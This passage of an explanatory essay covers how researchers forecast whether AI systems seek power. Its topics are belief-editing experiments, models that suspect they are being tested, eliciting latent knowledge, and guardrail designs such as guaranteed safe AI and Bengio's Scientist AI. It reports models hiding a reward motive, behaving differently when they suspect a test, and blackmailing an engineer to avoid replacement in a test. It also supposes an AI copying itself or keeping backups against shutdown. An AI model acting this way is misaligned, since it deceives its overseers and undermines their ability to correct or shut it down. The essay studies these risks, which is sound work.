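Researchers can also change one of an AI's beliefs and see whether it then seeks different resources. To find out why their AI saves money, the museum's engineers could run the same month of work twice, telling the AI in one run that the finance office pays every bill automatically and in the other that the AI must pay the bills itself. If it builds up a reserve only in the second run, it probably wants money as insurance against unpaid bills, and automatic payment would remove that reason. If it saves just as much in both, it has some other reason or did not believe what it was told.

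In Anthropic's replays of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, extra evidence that the internet was real changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. An experimenter therefore needs to check whether new evidence has changed the belief that guides the model's actions or only what it writes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a belief more directly. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included in its instructions a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number without that line.

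The translated activations mentioned the reward for even numbers. The researchers edited the translation so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, then turned both versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activations at a single point in its instructions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and the effect was larger than when they added a random change of the same kind. Because they hadn't changed the request or the written instructions, this is good evidence that they changed the consequences the model expected, and that this changed its choice.

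The same technique could test, for instance, whether an AI stops making backups once it represents shutdown as impossible. But the technique is still some way from being a dependable forecasting tool. The model's behaviour on the number task was brittle, and an edit meant to change the planned rhyme in a poem in another experiment worked only about half the time. Researchers also need to guess which belief matters, and they wouldn't think to edit an AI's beliefs about K before discovering K.

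### When the AI suspects a test

Most forecasts from experiments assume that an AI behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere, an assumption that has become harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have believed it was being tested, but considering the possibility could be enough to change what a model does.

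A model can be suspicious without saying so. Anthropic used translated activations to look for unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Mythos 5.2.

| Setting | Share with signs of unspoken suspicion |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

On ten of 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more than 5% of transcripts showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed this suspicion in writing. To check the measure, they rewrote test questions to look more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they rewrote. It also moved in the expected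 direction when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being in a test.

The percentages are useful for comparing settings, but they don't give the model's degree of belief. The researchers sampled 50 points in each response and counted the whole transcript as suspicious if any point showed suspicion. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, this method found less suspicion than the model had openly written, because the 50 points mostly missed the relevant passage.

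A simple calculation shows how badly suspicion could distort a forecast. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the AI suspects a test, *b* the rate at which it seizes some resource when it does, and *u* the rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is

s × b + (1 − s) × u

Suppose an AI never takes extra computing power when it suspects a test, but takes it in 10% of other runs. If it suspects 96% of tests, researchers will see it take extra computing power in only 0.4% of them. If it suspects only 1% of real tasks are tests, it will do so in 9.9% of real tasks, about 25 times as often.

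The error goes the other way for an AI that is less careful when it thinks its surroundings are simulated. If it takes the computing power in 10% of runs when it suspects a simulation and 0.4% otherwise, tests give a rate of 9.6%, while the rate in real use is about 0.5%. Researchers who don't know how suspicion affects an AI can't correct for the error, even if they measure *s* perfectly.

An AI's suspicion that it is being tested also complicates experiments that vary what it believes. Telling it that an engineer plans to switch it off may give it a reason to copy itself, but may also make the scenario look staged. A change in its behaviour could come from either belief. Researchers can measure suspicion with and without the shutdown threat, or weaken the model's internal representation of suspicion and run the test again, though weakening it could disturb other parts of the model's reasoning.

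The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed over whether such tests, which give an AI staged opportunities to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. It also noted that leading models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A test can still show that an AI is able to take a form of power, but restraint in a test is much weaker evidence that the AI would show restraint elsewhere.

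### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if an AI suspects nothing and has an accurate model of the world, people still need to translate what it knows into terms they understand. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

The museum could add a question-answering program to the AI that tracks K. Before each action, staff would ask, "Will this leave the hospital without power?" They would train the program on thousands of past cases, rewarding it when its answer matched what they found when they checked.

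At least two kinds of program would do well in this training. The first translates the AI's own knowledge into an answer. The second instead predicts what the staff will conclude from their cameras, grid maps and reports. When the staff are right, the two give the same answers. But if an action would overload a cable that is missing from the maps, and the AI's model contains enough information to predict this, the first program would answer yes and the second no. More training of the same kind would not help, because wherever the staff make a mistake without noticing it, they reward the wrong answer.

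*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the distinction precise by separating truthfulness from honesty. A truthful answer matches the actual environment. An honest one matches the agent's own best guess, so answering *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if

P_A(Y = y) ≥ P_A(Y = y′) for every other possible answer y′

where P_A is the probability in the agent's own model. If the agent gives a 70% probability to the hospital losing power and the hospital stays on, "yes" was honest but untrue. "No" would have been true but dishonest.

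*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if an agent is capable enough and knows its environment well enough, its honest answers will also be true. But rewarding true answers need not make an agent honest, because it can earn that reward without reporting its beliefs, as the program that predicts the staff's conclusions does.

Even an honest AI may also fail to warn us if its concepts differ from ours. If its model doesn't distinguish the hospital from a row of street lamps, its best guess about the hospital may be poor, and an honest answer would then be useless as a warning. Eliciting what an AI knows can't reveal distinctions its model doesn't make, so Wang's proposal to align world models would have to be carried out first.

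Natural language autoencoders avoid part of the ELK problem because they are trained to produce text from which an activation can be reconstructed, which doesn't require people to judge whether an answer is right. But text that allows a good reconstruction may still be a poor translation. For example, it might describe the temperature, internet traffic, grid load and office hours well enough to recover most of the activation without conveying that the AI combines them into one quantity and seeks to control it.

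### Building a model that people can inspect

Engineers could write a separate world model instead of deciphering the AI's own. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone with the right expertise can check.

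They argue that tests alone can't provide this kind of assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its precautions within a day. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold if conditions change, such as when other drivers start behaving more aggressively around it. They use bridge-building as their model for progress, because about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

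A proof can guard against power-seeking without identifying what the AI wants. Suppose the AI that tracks K can affect the electricity grid only through the museum's own supply, which a fuse limits to 100 kilowatts. Engineers can assume that the AI switches between zero and 100 kilowatts at whatever moments do the most damage. If the hospital keeps its power even then, the guarantee holds whether the AI is after K, money or anything else. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this sort of deliberate overestimate where feasible.

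Influence over people is much harder to handle this way. If engineers assume that any message could persuade the staff to do anything, they will have to block almost every message. If they assume less, they need a reliable model of persuasion. The specification raises similar difficulties, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are not easy to define formally in general.

A proof is also only as reliable as its world model. Their definition requires the model to cover every possible future effect relevant to the specification, so leaving out a single cable could invalidate the guarantee. Forecasters would have to list every route by which an AI could cause a prohibited harm, instead of everything it might want. That seems easier for a system with a few well-understood connections than for one with open access to the internet.

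*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper that sets out a research programme. More than two years later, the AI Security Institute reports that developers still cannot guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes having an AI build the inspectable model. This "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could help scientists directly or act as a guardrail, estimating the risk of harm from another AI's proposed action and blocking the action if that risk is too high. As with guaranteed safe AI, this would not require an explanation of why the other AI sought a particular resource.

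In the version that *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes, a program called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that might explain the data, written as ordinary sentences. A Predictor estimates how likely each one is and what would follow from it. For a complete set of alternatives *z*, its answers should obey the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Suppose *X* is "this action will cut off the hospital". The Predictor's estimates are a 30% chance that the hospital and the museum share a cable, a 40% risk of *X* if they do, and a 1% risk if they don't. Together these imply a risk of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 13%. If a direct query returns 2% instead, a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow or block the action depending on how the question is phrased. Training would penalise such inconsistencies, which people can check for without knowing the right answer.

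The design also addresses the ELK problem. A system that only imitates text might learn what people say about the hospital rather than what is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later formal argument for the design, therefore separates the event "author A wrote X" from the claim "X is true". The Predictor must treat the truth of X as one possible explanation for why the author wrote it, alongside others such as error or deceit.

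A guardrail needs more from a predictor than calibration on average. If 1% of actions are harmful, a predictor that always answers "1%" is perfectly calibrated, but a guardrail can't use it to tell the harmful actions from the rest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore also examines the balance between false alarms and missed dangers.

Consistency doesn't ensure that the Explainer proposes the right facts either. If it never proposes the shared cable, the Predictor could give the same reassuring answer by both routes. Writing explanations as sentences makes them easier to inspect but favours facts that sentences can express. A quantity like K might need a very long description, or the Explainer might give a simpler account that omits what matters. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be mostly interpretable, as those of human science are. This expectation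 is close to Wentworth's hypothesis about natural abstractions and would be doubtful in the same cases.

Another objection is that a sufficiently good predictor might affect the world or behave like an agent. A published election forecast, for instance, could change the result. Bengio and colleagues propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. They also want a training objective that has a single best solution and doesn't depend on what happens after the system answers. More computing power would then bring the system closer to accurate probabilities. With limited computing power, the system only approximates that solution, and its errors could be largest in the unfamiliar situations where people most need a forecast.

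The guardrail could also miss risk that builds up over many actions. If each of 500 actions independently carries a 0.1% risk of harm, all of them pass a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Operators could instead check the risk of the whole plan if they knew what the plan was.

LawZero, the Montreal organisation that Yoshua Bengio set up in June 2025, began with $40 million in charitable funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In November 2026, that article reported that researchers were still building the honest AI. The project's theory is more developed than it was in 2025. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has produced a formal safety case for using an honest AI to judge and block other models.
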